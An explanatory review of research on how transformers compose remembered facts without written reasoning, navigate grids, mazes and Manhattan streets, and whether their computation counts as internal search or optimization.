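These results are consistent with the standard account for two-hop questions, where Liu and colleagues found no inversion. In Llama 3-8B, the bridge was readable from layer 4.6 and the answer from layer 10.1. In a longer chain, an answer that is readable very early may be little more than a guess. If a question ends by asking for the capital of a country, a few capitals are likely candidates whatever the earlier hops are. The study shows that the order in which entities become readable is a poor guide to the order of the computation, at least beyond two hops.

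### What very long training teaches

Wang and colleagues' model learned to combine only some facts, and only after extremely long training. Their invented world had 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, or 40,000 in all. The model trained on every fact individually. It also trained on two-hop questions, but 5% of the facts never appeared in them. We'll call those facts unpracticed and the rest practiced.

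In one run, the training data had 7.2 two-hop questions for each practiced fact. The model fitted this data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it correctly answered at most 9.2% of new questions about practiced facts. Its accuracy on these new questions kept rising and approached 100% after about 50 times as many steps. Researchers call such delayed improvement grokking. Accuracy on questions that combined two unpracticed facts remained at zero, even after two million steps.

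A plausible explanation for the delay is how much the model has to store. Memorizing everything requires storing the 40,000 facts and about 273,600 two-hop answers. Chaining the lookups requires storing the facts in the lower layers and a second copy of those used for the second hop, at most 80,000 in total. The model memorizes first, but training includes a pressure toward small weights, which slowly favors the method that stores less. Wang and colleagues confirmed that stronger pressure speeds up the change. A higher ratio of two-hop questions to facts also speeds it up. With 18 questions per fact, the model reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished fitting the training data. More data at the same ratio did not have this effect.

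The need for a second copy also explains why the model fails on unpracticed facts. The upper layers store only the facts that training uses as a second hop. For questions about unpracticed facts, Wang and colleagues found the correct bridge in layer 5, where it should be, so the first lookup had worked. The upper layers had no copy of the second fact.

A control task supports this. When the model had to compare two entities, for example by saying which of two people is younger, it also succeeded with unpracticed facts. It can look up both ages at the same time in the same lower layers, so it needs no second copy. Its difficulty is therefore with using the result of one lookup to start another, not with combining facts in general.

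### Which of the two facts needs practice

Zhang and colleagues used almost the same setup in August 2026 but tested the two hops separately. Their eight-layer model reached perfect accuracy on questions that combined two practiced facts. Later in training, it also improved on questions where only the second fact was practiced. When the second fact was unpracticed, accuracy stayed near chance, whether or not the first was practiced.

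When the model answers a single question, such as when Michelle Obama was born, it has found 1964 by layer 5, and the upper layers only have to pass it on. For such questions, a single linear map could predict the final vector almost perfectly from the vector after layer 5. The map did much worse on two-hop questions, because the upper layers still have to look up a fact. Training on a fact by itself therefore never teaches the upper layers to look that fact up.

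Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, moved the test to ordinary language. They invented biographies for 100,000 people, giving each person attributes such as a birthday, a university and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. They split the people into an exposed group, who could appear in two-hop statements during pretraining, and a held-out group, who appeared only in single facts. Friends and enemies always came from the same group.

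A GPT-2 model trained from scratch without two-hop statements, which join two facts, answered 97% of single-fact questions about held-out people but about 1% of two-hop questions. Fine-tuning the model on two-hop questions afterward raised accuracy for the exposed group to 8%. Models with 124 to 774 million parameters all scored about 1% on the held-out group.

Karmim and colleagues next tried nine ways of adding material to pretraining, eight of which included two-hop statements about the exposed group. Some statements named the bridge, as in "Zinedine's closest friend, Thierry, was born in 1977", while others left it out. Some were ordinary sentences and others were structured records. The table shows some of the GPT-2 results. Scores for the exposed group cover only people whose questions were not in the fine-tuning data.

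| Two-hop statements in pretraining | Exposed, two hops | Held-out, one hop | Held-out, two hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that name the bridge | 2% | 89% | 2% |
| Sentences that omit the bridge | 54% | 75% | 1% |
| Records that omit the bridge | 71% | 40% | 1% |
| All four kinds | 76% | 82% | 1% |

Practice never transferred to the held-out group. In some conditions this is weak evidence, because the model had also forgotten many single facts about that group. Their biographies probably made up too small a share of the training data. The cleanest comparison is a Llama-style model trained on records that omit the bridge. It answered 99% of single questions about held-out people but only 1% of two-hop questions about them, compared with 77% of two-hop questions about the exposed group.

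Even the exposed group's scores may overstate how well the models combine facts. The people in this group had appeared in two-hop statements during pretraining, so the models could have memorized some of the combined facts. Karmim and colleagues also suspect that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general method. Three-hop accuracy was 1 to 2% in every condition.

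Large pretrained models show a milder form of the problem. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Pretraining presents real facts in many contexts, which may leave usable copies in more layers. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether related facts that occur together in ordinary documents can replace deliberate practice.

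### Giving the second lookup what it needs

If the upper layers can't look up a fact, one remedy is to train them to do so. Zhang and colleagues continued training only the layers from 5 upward on unpracticed single facts, feeding those layers internal vectors for the entity and the relation instead of tokens. This substantially improved accuracy on the questions the model had failed, without any two-hop examples, but it requires an extra stage of training.

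Another remedy is to run the same layers twice, so that every fact the model stores is available for both hops. Wang and colleagues tried this by giving the lower four layers the same weights as the upper four. The model learned to combine unpracticed facts, though much more slowly than practiced ones. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect for each kind of question, using invented facts and real ones from a large knowledge base. The table shows the scores of their GPT-style models.

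| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary layers, invented facts | Reused layers, invented facts | Reused layers, real facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practiced | Practiced | Perfect | 100% | 100% |
| Unpracticed | Practiced | Partial improvement | 97% | 98% |
| Practiced | Unpracticed | Near chance | 97% | 79% |
| Unpracticed | Unpracticed | Near chance | 84% | 66% |

Reusing the layers works only if the first run produces a vector for the bridge that is similar enough to an ordinary input for the second run to use. After layer 4, the cosine similarity between the bridge's vector and its input vector was 0.68 with reused layers and 0.35 with ordinary layers, where 1 would mean the same direction.

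Reusing layers works less well for facts that a model learns later. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), He, Zhang and colleagues taught 2,000 new facts to models that reused layers and had already learned to combine facts. The models could use a new fact for the first hop almost immediately. When the second hop needed a new fact, they found the correct bridge but not the answer. To find the answer, they needed either another long period of training or many more examples that combined the new facts.

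Plain reuse also seems to need a lot of practice. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) gave their models only two two-hop questions per practiced fact. A plain looped model then correctly answered at most 1.2% of questions about entities that had never served as a bridge. Their Baton models convert the predicted bridge entity back into its ordinary input vector before the second run, and two of the three versions answered 98 to 100% correctly.

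Zhang and Chen propose three conditions for success:

- Both hops use the same computation that answers single questions.
- The bridge enters the second hop in the same form as an ordinary input token.
- The last position can't read an answer that the model worked out in the first run.

The last condition is needed because, if the model can copy an answer from its first run, single facts no longer train the lookup in the second run, and unpracticed facts provide no other training.

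These high scores came from training on the final answer alone, as in many controlled studies, whereas language models ordinarily learn to predict every token. When Zhang and Chen trained their most successful version to predict every token, its accuracy peaked at 78% on average and then declined. Cleaning up the training targets raised the peak to 93% but did not prevent the decline. The model could still recall both facts but failed at the second hop. A repair that works in a controlled study may therefore not last through ordinary language-model training.

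Some methods train the model directly on intermediate results. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports that such training brought a 1.5-billion-parameter model close to the two-hop accuracy it reached with written reasoning.

### The identity bridge

That September, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) proposed a much simpler fix in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*. In the example, Michelle Obama is an output of the first fact and an input to the second, and nothing in training forces the model to connect these two roles. Lin and colleagues therefore added one short training example for each bridge entity, in which the model receives the entity and must repeat it.

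With these examples, GPT-2-style models answered two-hop questions without having trained on any. So did a one-layer model that only adds up a fixed list of scores for each input token, even though such a model can't do one lookup after another. The invented scores below show how it can succeed.

| Input token | Michelle Obama | Another person | 1964 | Another year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
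| Michelle Obama | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| wife | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| born | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Adding the rows for "Barack Obama" and "wife" gives Michelle Obama the highest total, 4. Adding the row for "born" as well gives 1964 the highest total, 5. That answer depends on the 1 for 1964 in Barack Obama's row, which no training example requires. Michelle Obama's row needs a 1 for 1964 because she was born that year, and a 2 for her own name because the model has to repeat it. Barack Obama's row needs only the 2. Training tends to find weights with few independent patterns, so his row takes on her whole pattern, including the link to 1964. Lin and colleagues prove that this happens in the simplest version of the task, and that the model fails without the repeated names.

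The model has thus learned a direct association between Barack Obama and 1964. This shortcut works less well when each person has several relations. If the data also include Barack Obama's mother, his row must give her birth year a high score too. The word "wife" adds the same scores whoever the subject is, so adding the two sets of scores doesn't reliably separate the two years. As Lin and colleagues increased the number of first relations from one to nine, the accuracy of the one-layer model and the standard GPT-2 model fell together. This suggests that the full transformer mostly used the same shortcut.

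Starting training with smaller weights, or penalizing large weights more strongly, restored much of the accuracy. The model's vectors for the first fact then moved closer to those for the bridge entity, which would be expected if the model had begun to combine the facts in steps.

### Composition or association

A model can answer a two-hop question correctly by association alone. One test question is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge is 1984 and the answer is the United States. A model could get this right because Johansson's name often appears near "United States", or because the United States is a common answer. Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in training, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*

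Invented facts rule out earlier exposure, but the identity-bridge results show that a model can still form an association between the two ends of the chain during the experiment. Lin and colleagues found signs of this in pretrained models too. After fine-tuning the models on single facts, they gave them prompts that skipped the first relation, such as "the novel was born in the city of". The models assigned more probability to the city where the novel's author was born. The increase was small for two-hop questions the models still got wrong.

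High accuracy after grokking can also be misleading. He et al. gave one group of models extra training examples that used the set-aside facts only for the second hop. Accuracy rose late in training, as in ordinary grokking, but the correct bridge did not appear in the middle layers, and the models could not combine new facts with old ones.

Khandelwal and Pavlick looked inside models for the intermediate result in 18 tasks, which included factual questions, translation and arithmetic. They considered only examples where the model could do both steps separately. The smallest Llama 3 model failed to combine the steps in 72% of these examples, and the largest, with 405 billion parameters, failed in 39%. The intermediate result was clear in some tasks. For example, when the model had to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite appeared first. But when it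 had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director did not appear, even when the answer was correct.

In most examples, the bridge was either clearly visible or clearly missing, and its visibility was only weakly related to accuracy. The geometry of the model's vectors better predicted whether the bridge would be visible. It tended to be missing when adding one fixed vector to the input's embedding gave a result near the answer, so that a single step could replace both. For films, this may partly be association, since a film's period suggests roughly when its director was born.

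A bridge could be present in a form the logit lens doesn't show. Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results with a second way of reading activations and with an intervention, so a hidden bridge is less likely. Large models thus appear to use both stepwise composition and direct jumps, depending on the task.

### How many hops large models manage

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt measured how well large models chain facts without writing any steps. His questions link real but unrelated facts, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" He designed the dataset so that always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single steps correctly, so missing knowledge was not what held it back.

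In some tests, Greenblatt placed the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. These filler tokens contain no information, but they give the model more positions where it can compute.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

On four hops, every model was at or near chance. The much older GPT-4 scored 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three. The filler doesn't add layers, so it can't lengthen the chain directly. It may help the same way register tokens help the tree model, by allowing more work in parallel.

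The scores depend on which facts are tested. On two-hop questions about better-known facts, Opus 4 rose to 52% with filler while Gemini 3 Pro fell to 53%. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt suppressed it indirectly and counted any response that showed reasoning as wrong. Greenblatt puts the chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated Gemini's scores at a bit less than 10%. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may score higher.

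Recalling the facts seems to be a larger obstacle than the number of steps. When Greenblatt put a table of possible facts for each hop in the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 was perfect on two and three hops and more than 75% accurate on four. But much smaller models have difficulty with even two hops over facts in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that only its largest models, with 8 billion parameters, reached about 50% on such a test, where guessing gives 33%.

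Greenblatt also tested questions that need several facts at once. Gemini 3 Pro was right 89% of the time and Opus 4.5 about 86% when asked to add two remembered numbers, such as an atomic number and the age at which someone died. When they had to name the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, accuracy dropped to 36% and 7%. As in Wang and colleagues' comparison task, the models did much better when they could look up the facts in parallel than when one lookup depended on the result of another.

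## Navigation in grids and mazes

The routes a transformer trains on seem to affect whether it learns a map of a space or only rules for getting around in it. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) compared a model trained on random walks with models trained to find shortest paths. The random-walk model appeared to learn where each place was, while the shortest-path models did well mainly on problems like those in their training. But the models' training differed in several ways, so models trained on taxi routes through Manhattan give clearer evidence that the routes themselves matter.

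### Three models on a small grid

The grid has 4×4 squares, each with a random two-letter name. The input describes a walk as alternating names and directions, such as "aa NORTH bb WEST cc SOUTH dd EAST", after which the walker is back at aa. The names change with every example, so a model has to infer the layout of the squares from the moves.

All three models use the 12-layer GPT-2 small design and trained on a million examples:

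- The foraging model learned to predict every step of 120-step random walks.
- The Hamiltonian model read a walk that visits each square exactly once (a Hamiltonian path), then had to write a shortest path between two given squares.
- The hybrid model started as a copy of the trained Hamiltonian model and continued with the same task, but read random walks of 10 to 50 steps.

The two shortest-path models received feedback only on the path they wrote, not on the walk they read.

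### From reversing a move to locating a square

On 5×5 grids absent from its training data, the foraging model predicted a valid next step 98.3% of the time. After two or three steps of a walk, its predictions were always valid, apparently because it tended to reverse the last move, which is always legal and leads to a square already named in the walk. Accuracy dropped to 71% at around 11 steps, as this tendency weakened, and rose above 96% after 30 steps, when the walk had usually revealed enough of the grid for the model to name other neighbors.

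Even when the tendency to reverse was strongest, reversing was only about 12% more likely than a typical alternative. That is still enough to determine the move if the model always picks the most likely option.

A linear probe on the model's activations explained 15% of the variation in squares' coordinates at layer 1 and 93% at layer 8. In the last two layers, squares with the same legal moves had similar vectors, so the four central squares formed one group.

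To find the layer at which the model stops needing the list of moves, Baumgartner and colleagues erased the vectors of all earlier direction tokens at the input to one layer, then had the model complete a loop. For a single step out and back, accuracy was 100% when they erased the vectors at layer 2. For loops of 4 to 12 steps, accuracy was near zero when they erased the vectors in the early layers and 100% from layer 8 onward.

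When the attention output of layer 1 was copied from one prompt into another with a different square and direction, the model named the square that lay in the copied direction from the second prompt's current square in 97.4% of trials. The copied vector therefore specifies a direction to move, and only rarely a destination.

These interventions are good evidence for how the model handles a single move, and they show that by layer 8 it has transferred the information it needs out of the earlier direction tokens. They don't show that the model uses the coordinates, because it could complete a loop by checking where the moves cancel out. Nobody edited the coordinates to test whether the model would act as if it were somewhere else. The team also describes the computation in the intermediate layers as largely a black box.

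### How the shortest-path models fail

The Hamiltonian model scored 100% on its own task but 0% on walks of any other length. On 5×5 grids, it solved only 3.6% of paths from one edge to the opposite edge. Such a path takes four moves in the same direction, one more than a 4×4 grid allows.

The hybrid model was over 97% accurate with walks of 10 to 50 steps. It solved 78% of the edge-to-edge paths, but averaged 42.2% on 5×5 grids and 17.4% on 6×6 grids. When start and goal were farther apart than the six-move maximum in training, it solved 28.6%.

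The Hamiltonian model gave almost identical vectors to squares that mirror each other across the middle of the grid. Baumgartner and colleagues regard this as a shortcut that exploits regularities in the training walks. A 4×4 grid has only 552 Hamiltonian paths, counting both directions, so there are few such walks to learn from. But mirrored squares often need different moves, so a model that answers perfectly must still distinguish them somewhere.

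When the team erased the direction tokens in these models, accuracy recovered gradually over the 12 layers. The team concludes that the models keep recomputing positions from the moves and never form a stable map. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the foraging model had to complete loops while these models had to write whole paths. The team acknowledges that it did not explain mechanistically why the shortest-path models are brittle.

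### Why aimless walks might teach more

A random walk often returns to a square by a new route. To predict that square's name, the model has to map two different series of moves to the same place. A shortest path never returns to a square, so a model can predict much of it by learning which turns usually come next.

This explanation doesn't fully fit the grid experiment. Writing a shortest path there also requires knowledge of the layout, because the path often joins squares that were far apart in the walk.

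Reading random walks was not enough to give the hybrid model the foraging model's method. The hybrid model generalized better than the Hamiltonian model but relied on the direction tokens in the same way. Perhaps a model builds a map only if it has to predict the walks, which the hybrid model never had to do. Or perhaps fine-tuning didn't replace the working method of the model that the hybrid started from.

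The amount of feedback differed too. The foraging model predicted 120 steps per example, while the shortest paths averaged four squares. Over all of training, the foraging model predicted about 240 million steps and the Hamiltonian model about 48 million squares.

Their scores on larger grids aren't comparable either, because predicting one legal step is easier than writing a whole shortest path. A fairer test would be to train a shortest-path model to also predict foraging walks, or to fine-tune the foraging model to find shortest paths.

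### The same question on Manhattan's streets

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, made a comparison with fewer of these problems. They trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. Each route gave an origin, a destination and the turns between them. The routes were shortest paths, "noisy" shortest paths computed with altered street lengths, or random walks. The 4,580 intersections stay the same in every example, so the models can store the map in their weights.

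The shortest-path model found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips, but detours often made it fail. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. With 50% of turns replaced, it completed no valid routes, while the random-walk model still completed 97%.

They nevertheless concluded that even the random-walk model lacked a coherent map, because some of the streets they reconstructed from its routes were physically impossible. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same models and disagreed. They ran the test that the grid experiment lacked, replacing the vector for the taxi's current intersection with the vector for an intersection next to the goal. The random-walk model then usually made the right move for the new location.

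| Measure | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where the edit works in most tests | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Next intersection predicted correctly by a probe | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Trips completed with frequent, unfavorable detours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

The last two columns give the fairest comparison because the shortest-path model is smaller than the other two, which share the same design and training objective. The noisy-path model processed more tokens than the random-walk model (8.4 billion compared with 4.7 billion), though it saw the same data five times. The difference is therefore most likely due to the kind of route, although the random walks also provided more distinct examples.

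The shortest-path model contains information about its position but relies on it less than the random-walk models do. A trained probe identified the intersection with 92% accuracy, but the position edit produced the right move in only 27% of tests, compared with 82 to 87% for the random-walk models.

Beckmann and colleagues traced the random-walk model's illegal moves mostly to errors about its own location. The vectors for thousands of intersections overlap, so when the signal for the right one is weak, the model can mistake its location for another intersection. More than half of the trips that left the streets did so after at least 60 moves, with at least 20 still to go. Such situations made up only 0.1% of ordinary random-walk data. Random walks can therefore also leave gaps in the data, which is a different problem from the over-long graphs in the connectivity study.

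The random-walk model chooses each turn by combining two local rules. The vector for the current intersection favors legal moves, while a separate "goal compass" favors moves toward the destination. When the researchers removed the compass, the share of long trips that reached the goal fell from 94% to 23%, but more than 99% of moves were still legal. The model can follow these rules without planning a complete route in advance, and its routes wander, as those in its training data did.

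A model can have a good map of its environment and still plan poorly. *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning* (2024) reports that transformers trained on random walks through simulated rooms predicted what came next almost perfectly but failed badly at finding shortest paths. A separate path-finding program succeeded when given a map extracted from a modified transformer.

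### Reading and editing a maze

Heading toward the goal works less well in a maze, where the right route may first lead away from it. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) gave their models a shuffled list of connections between neighboring cells, then a start and a target. Their best model, with 12 layers, reached the target in 99.2% of 6×6 mazes and stayed within the walls in 84.0%. In 7×7 mazes, larger than the dense mazes in its training data, it still reached the target 98.4% of the time, but only 29.7% of its routes were valid, so most of its routes to the target went through walls. A model that falls back on heading for the target could make such errors, though the researchers didn't test this explanation.

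Probes could reconstruct most of the maze's walls from the vector at a single token, the one that marks the start of the path, and worked best at layer 2. A smaller model, trained only on mazes without forks, had no such clear map, perhaps because following a path without choices doesn't require knowing the rest of the maze. Some of its attention heads focused on neighboring cells not blocked by a wall, though. This evidence is correlational, and the team left causal tests to later work.

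Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) reported some of those tests in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*. They studied two six-layer models that solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. In the first layer, attention heads combine the two cells of each connection at the semicolon that follows it, much as the tree model combines the two ends of each edge. The team then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a vector into a few active features, to find features for individual connections.

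Switching on one of these features could make a model route through a connection that wasn't in the maze. This worked 35% of the time in the more accurate model. Adding connections generally worked better than removing them. Every removal failed in the more accurate model, but only because the test mazes had more connections than it could handle as input. That model could sometimes use an extra connection added by switching on a feature, even when adding the connection to its input would have made it fail.

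The representation therefore affects the route, but neither study showed how the later layers compute the route from it. Like trees, these mazes have one path between any two cells, but their connections have no direction. A cell can have up to four connections, so a single backward lookup from the target may not identify the next cell, unlike in the tree model. The transformers might rule out dead ends, merge partial paths or use some other method.

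### Maze solvers in 2026

Two studies from 2026 examined small models that solve 30×30 mazes by running the same layers repeatedly. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) found that one such model forms most of its route in the first round. The model keeps two running states. Replacing one of them with the same state from a different maze, starting in the fourth round, reduced the share of valid routes by 43 to 56 percentage points, so that state evidently carries the route. Probes could read facts about the path with about 90% accuracy, but removing the directions they used did no more damage than removing random ones.

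In *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, Miyanishi and Morimura (2026) added noise to the vector for one cell and measured where the effects appeared. In one model, 58% of the change during an update stayed within one step along the path, compared with about 3% expected by chance. Across rounds, the figure was only 4%. This fits a method in which local updates accumulate into a whole route, but the experiment measured only how far each update reaches, so it doesn't identify the rule each update follows.

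Larger models are harder to edit. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes patching a 20-billion-parameter language model, as it moved around a grid, with activations from runs where the agent or its goal was in a different place. Patching one layer never changed the next move in 456 attempts, while patching all the layers always did.

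Models that can write out their reasoning don't need to find a route in one pass. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 96% of mazes shown as images and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 79%. The models turned each image into a text grid and listed possible paths. They gave up when a path was too long to work through within their token limit.

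## When a chain of local rules counts as search

Researchers use different words for similar computations. Saparov and colleagues write that their graph model searches from every node in parallel. Brinkmann and colleagues say their tree model performs deduction up to a certain depth and then resorts to simple heuristics. *The Depth Ceiling* (April 2026) aims to measure latent planning with star-graph experiments. The labels differ partly because the models differ and partly because people disagree about what search means.

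### Searching by an objective and solving problems in general

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches for options that score high on an objective it also represents internally. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger called optimization "notoriously difficult to define" and described this definition as very mechanistic.

Behavior alone would be too weak a test, because any object behaves as if it had some objective. Hubinger and colleagues point out that we can assign a bottle cap an objective that equals 1 if the cap does what it actually does and 0 otherwise. The cap achieves this objective perfectly, but we learn nothing about the cap from that.

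They were mainly worried about systems that push toward a coherent but unsafe outcome. In a footnote, they say they assumed that search gives a system enough structure to have coherent objectives, but add that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. A model that doesn't meet their definition could therefore still be the kind of system they were worried about.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, uses a broader definition. In a discussion of Ivan Vendrov's essay *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), Wentworth described general search as a process that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it or scores well. The process may list possible actions and evaluate each one, but Wentworth considers that very inefficient. People working on hard problems spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies.

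Vendrov uses "search" more narrowly, for a process that evaluates multiple candidates before returning the best one. The more candidates a process evaluates, the more search-like it is.

Gauss-Jordan elimination is a standard method that works on any set of linear equations. It computes the solution directly, without trying out possible solutions. Vendrov thinks it would be strange to call this search, but Wentworth's definition seems to include it. Climbing a tree from the goal is similar, since it computes the path without trying any others.

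### Selecting and steering

Abram Demski argued in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that Hubinger and colleagues had defined only one of two things people call optimization. In selection, a process can try any option, gets feedback on how good each one is, and commits only to its final output. In control, a system follows a single path and uses feedback to steer along the way. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can't fly two routes and keep the better one, and each turn limits where it can go next.

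Selection and control often occur together. A chess program is a controller because every move it makes counts in a real game, but it chooses each move by examining many possible continuations, which is selection. Demski writes that putting a search inside a controller is the best known way to make the controller powerful, but thinks that systems start to resemble agents before that stage. Plants, for example, achieve complicated results with no apparent search and no explicit target.

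Selection can also contain control. A good search algorithm has to choose which option to evaluate next, and it can't recover the computation wasted on a poor choice. The better its choices, the fewer bad options it evaluates. Vendrov notes that an infinitely efficient search would never consider a worse option, and would then be the same as optimal control.

Demski doesn't formalize the distinction between selection and control, and admits to being somewhat confused about it. It may separate two ways of analyzing a system rather than two kinds of system. Calling something a selection process is a claim about how it works internally, whereas a controller can work in any way that gets results.

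### The heuristics hypothesis

An opposing view, the heuristics hypothesis, holds that a neural network's computation consists of simple local functions that the network learns from its training data and chains together across layers. "Heuristic" here means any such function, including exact ones like the backward lookup in a tree. Supporters accept that models may search or plan, but they think that heuristics carry out the search and that models handle new problems by combining familiar heuristics in new ways.

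The main weakness of this view is that any computation can be broken into simple functions if there is no limit on how many. We can understand every logic gate in a computer without knowing which program the computer is running. To make predictions, the hypothesis needs further limits, for example that each heuristic depends on fewer than five earlier ones.

GPT-4's results on shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, show how hard it can be to distinguish an algorithm from a chain of heuristics. When GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, it was unusually good at decoding shifts of 13, by far the most common kind, which suggests that it had learned rules for that cipher. It was also better at small shifts than at large ones, which suggests that it moves through the alphabet step by step. But a heuristic that moves one letter at a time,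 and that the model can chain only so many times, would produce the same pattern. Which of the two to call it is a choice of words. Looking inside the model for a component that turns each letter into the next would be more informative.

### Four questions to ask of a model

These views suggest four questions that researchers can check:

1. Does the model represent several candidates?
2. Does the goal decide among them?
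3. Does the model reuse the same step at different depths?
4. Does the method work on problems unlike those in training?

Selection requires several candidates and a goal used to choose among them. Wentworth's definition depends more on how broad a class of problems the method can solve. Asking whether the same method is reused across situations distinguishes a general procedure from a collection of rules for particular situations. The heuristics hypothesis tends to treat the two alike.

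*Searching for Search (old)*, a set of draft notes on search in transformers, suggests that if a model considers a future state and acts on its evaluation of that state, there should be a causal chain from the activations that represent the state to the action. Finding candidates with a probe isn't enough to show that the model considers them.

Failing to find candidates is also inconclusive. *Searching for Search* (2022), an essay from the AI company Conjecture, points out that the candidates may not look like solutions. A chess player might go through the opponent's threats instead of possible moves, because a single threat rules out every move that fails to deal with it. A researcher who looked only for representations of moves would miss this kind of search.

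Reusing a step is harder for a transformer than for an ordinary program, because the model normally has to learn the step again in every layer that uses it. *Searching for Search* gives this as a reason to doubt that transformers learn algorithms that repeatedly call an evaluation function. But a layer uses the same weights at every token position, so a model can apply one step to many candidates at once if each candidate has its own position.

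Failure on unfamiliar problems doesn't rule out search either, because a real search can run out of steps. The way the model fails is often more informative than the failure alone.

### The cases compared

The table applies the four questions to the cases from earlier sections. The row for Manhattan routes describes the model trained on random walks.

| Case | Several candidates? | Does the goal decide? | Same step reused? | Works on unfamiliar problems? | Beyond its reach |
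|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing a tree | No, each node has only one parent | It sets the starting point, but there is nothing to decide | Yes, one lookup per layer | Works on new trees of the same size | Guesses a child that isn't a leaf |
| Merging reachable sets | Yes, it covers all nodes at once but doesn't rank them | Probably only at the end | Yes, merges in successive layers | Only slightly longer lookaheads | Guesses between branches |
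| Graph connectivity | It covers all pairs, but they aren't alternatives | No, the task has no goal | Yes, each layer extends the reach | Yes, with suitable training data | Misses connections or relies on edge counts |
| Star graphs | Apparently not when it works back from the goal | It sets the starting point | Probably, one lookup after another | Somewhat deeper stars | Often stops partway along the right branch |
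| Arithmetic | Yes, many answers receive scores | The problem determines the scores | Mostly not, different rules vote side by side | Addition also works for months | The right answer gets too little support |
| Two remembered facts | Usually one bridge entity | The question determines both lookups | Not in ordinary models, which need a second copy of the facts | Not if the second fact is unpracticed | Finds the bridge but not the second fact |
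| Manhattan routes | Yes, the possible next turns | Yes, it favors turns toward the destination | Yes, at every turn, in a new forward pass | Often copes with detours | Loses track of its location |

No case gets a clear yes on all four questions, and the cases that come close do so in different ways.

### Goals without alternatives, and alternatives without goals

The tree task calls for a choice between the root's children. On short paths, the tree model avoids this choice by climbing from the goal, so it uses the goal but compares no alternatives. Its fallback rule compares the current node's children but favors those that aren't leaves, whatever the goal is.

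The tree model comes closest to selection when paths are long. Its register tokens contain partial paths from many starting points, and the last position copies from one that overlaps the path from the goal. The goal therefore affects which partial path the model uses, but the model could choose by checking for overlap, without comparing how good the paths are.

*The Depth Ceiling* used star graphs because simple heuristics can't solve them. The paper contrasts them with Blocksworld, a block-stacking benchmark where shallow heuristics can score fairly well. High accuracy on a star graph is therefore strong evidence of a multi-step computation that depends on the goal. It isn't evidence that the model compares branches, since a chain of lookups starting at the goal never visits the wrong branches.

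### Covering every node without ranking any

Path merging more reasonably counts as search, because the model works out which nodes are reachable from each of several neighbors, then uses the goal to choose one neighbor. It can do most of the computation before using the goal.

The choice at the end can be very simple, because a node either reaches the goal or doesn't. Demski describes a filter, which accepts some options and rejects others, as the most basic example of selection. By that standard, path merging qualifies as selection, but only weakly.

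The look-ahead construction by Ma and Sojoudi also filters without ranking, since it doesn't compare the children that can reach the goal. They separately analyze a stronger policy that ranks those children and picks the one with the shortest remaining distance.

Ye and colleagues' connectivity model uses a similar mechanism, but its task requires no choice between alternatives. It has to report every connection in the graph, so the correct output is the same however it is later used. A program could use that output to find a route, and the search would then take place partly outside the model.

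### Scoring answers and choosing turns

Arithmetic has the most candidates, because the model scores every number token and chooses the one with the highest score. This resembles the last step of a selection process, but the model doesn't test an answer and then improve it. It also doesn't explore a series of possible steps, as a path-finding program does.

If scoring every possible output were enough to count as search, almost every classifier would qualify. *Searching for Search* gives the example of an image classifier, which narrows a huge variety of images down to a single label layer by layer, but few people would call that the kind of optimization they are worried about.

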